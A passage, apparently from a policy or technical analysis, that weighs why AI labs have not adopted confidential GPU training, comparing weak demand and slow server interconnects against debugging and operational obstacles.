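| Lack of demand | Labs that rent from cloud companies adopt it before labs with their own machines | No sign of it |

The row on logins is the most informative because in case (a), where a lab shuts out only the cloud host, its engineers keep most of their debugging tools. If debugging were the main obstacle, labs that rent their machines should have adopted case (a) soon after multi-GPU protection became available. No lab has announced doing so. Weak demand and the slow connection between servers explain this better than operational needs do.

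In cases (b) and (c), where a lab denies plaintext access to its own infrastructure engineers or to everyone, the operational explanation is much more plausible. A lab would have to build the export policies, replay tests and emergency procedures before it could rely on a confidential run, and parts of that system have never been tested on a large training job. But this explanation is inferred from how training works, since there is no public account of a lab that tried confidential training and gave up because it could not debug the run.

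Part of the reason may be the order in which a lab meets these obstacles. It first needs a reason to pay for the protection, and then hardware that can connect thousands of protected GPUs. It finds out how hard the debugging is only once such a run is under way. If most labs stop at the first or second step, the lack of complaints about debugging is not evidence that debugging would be easy. Faster connections between servers could make the operational problems more visible, because more labs would get far enough to run into them.
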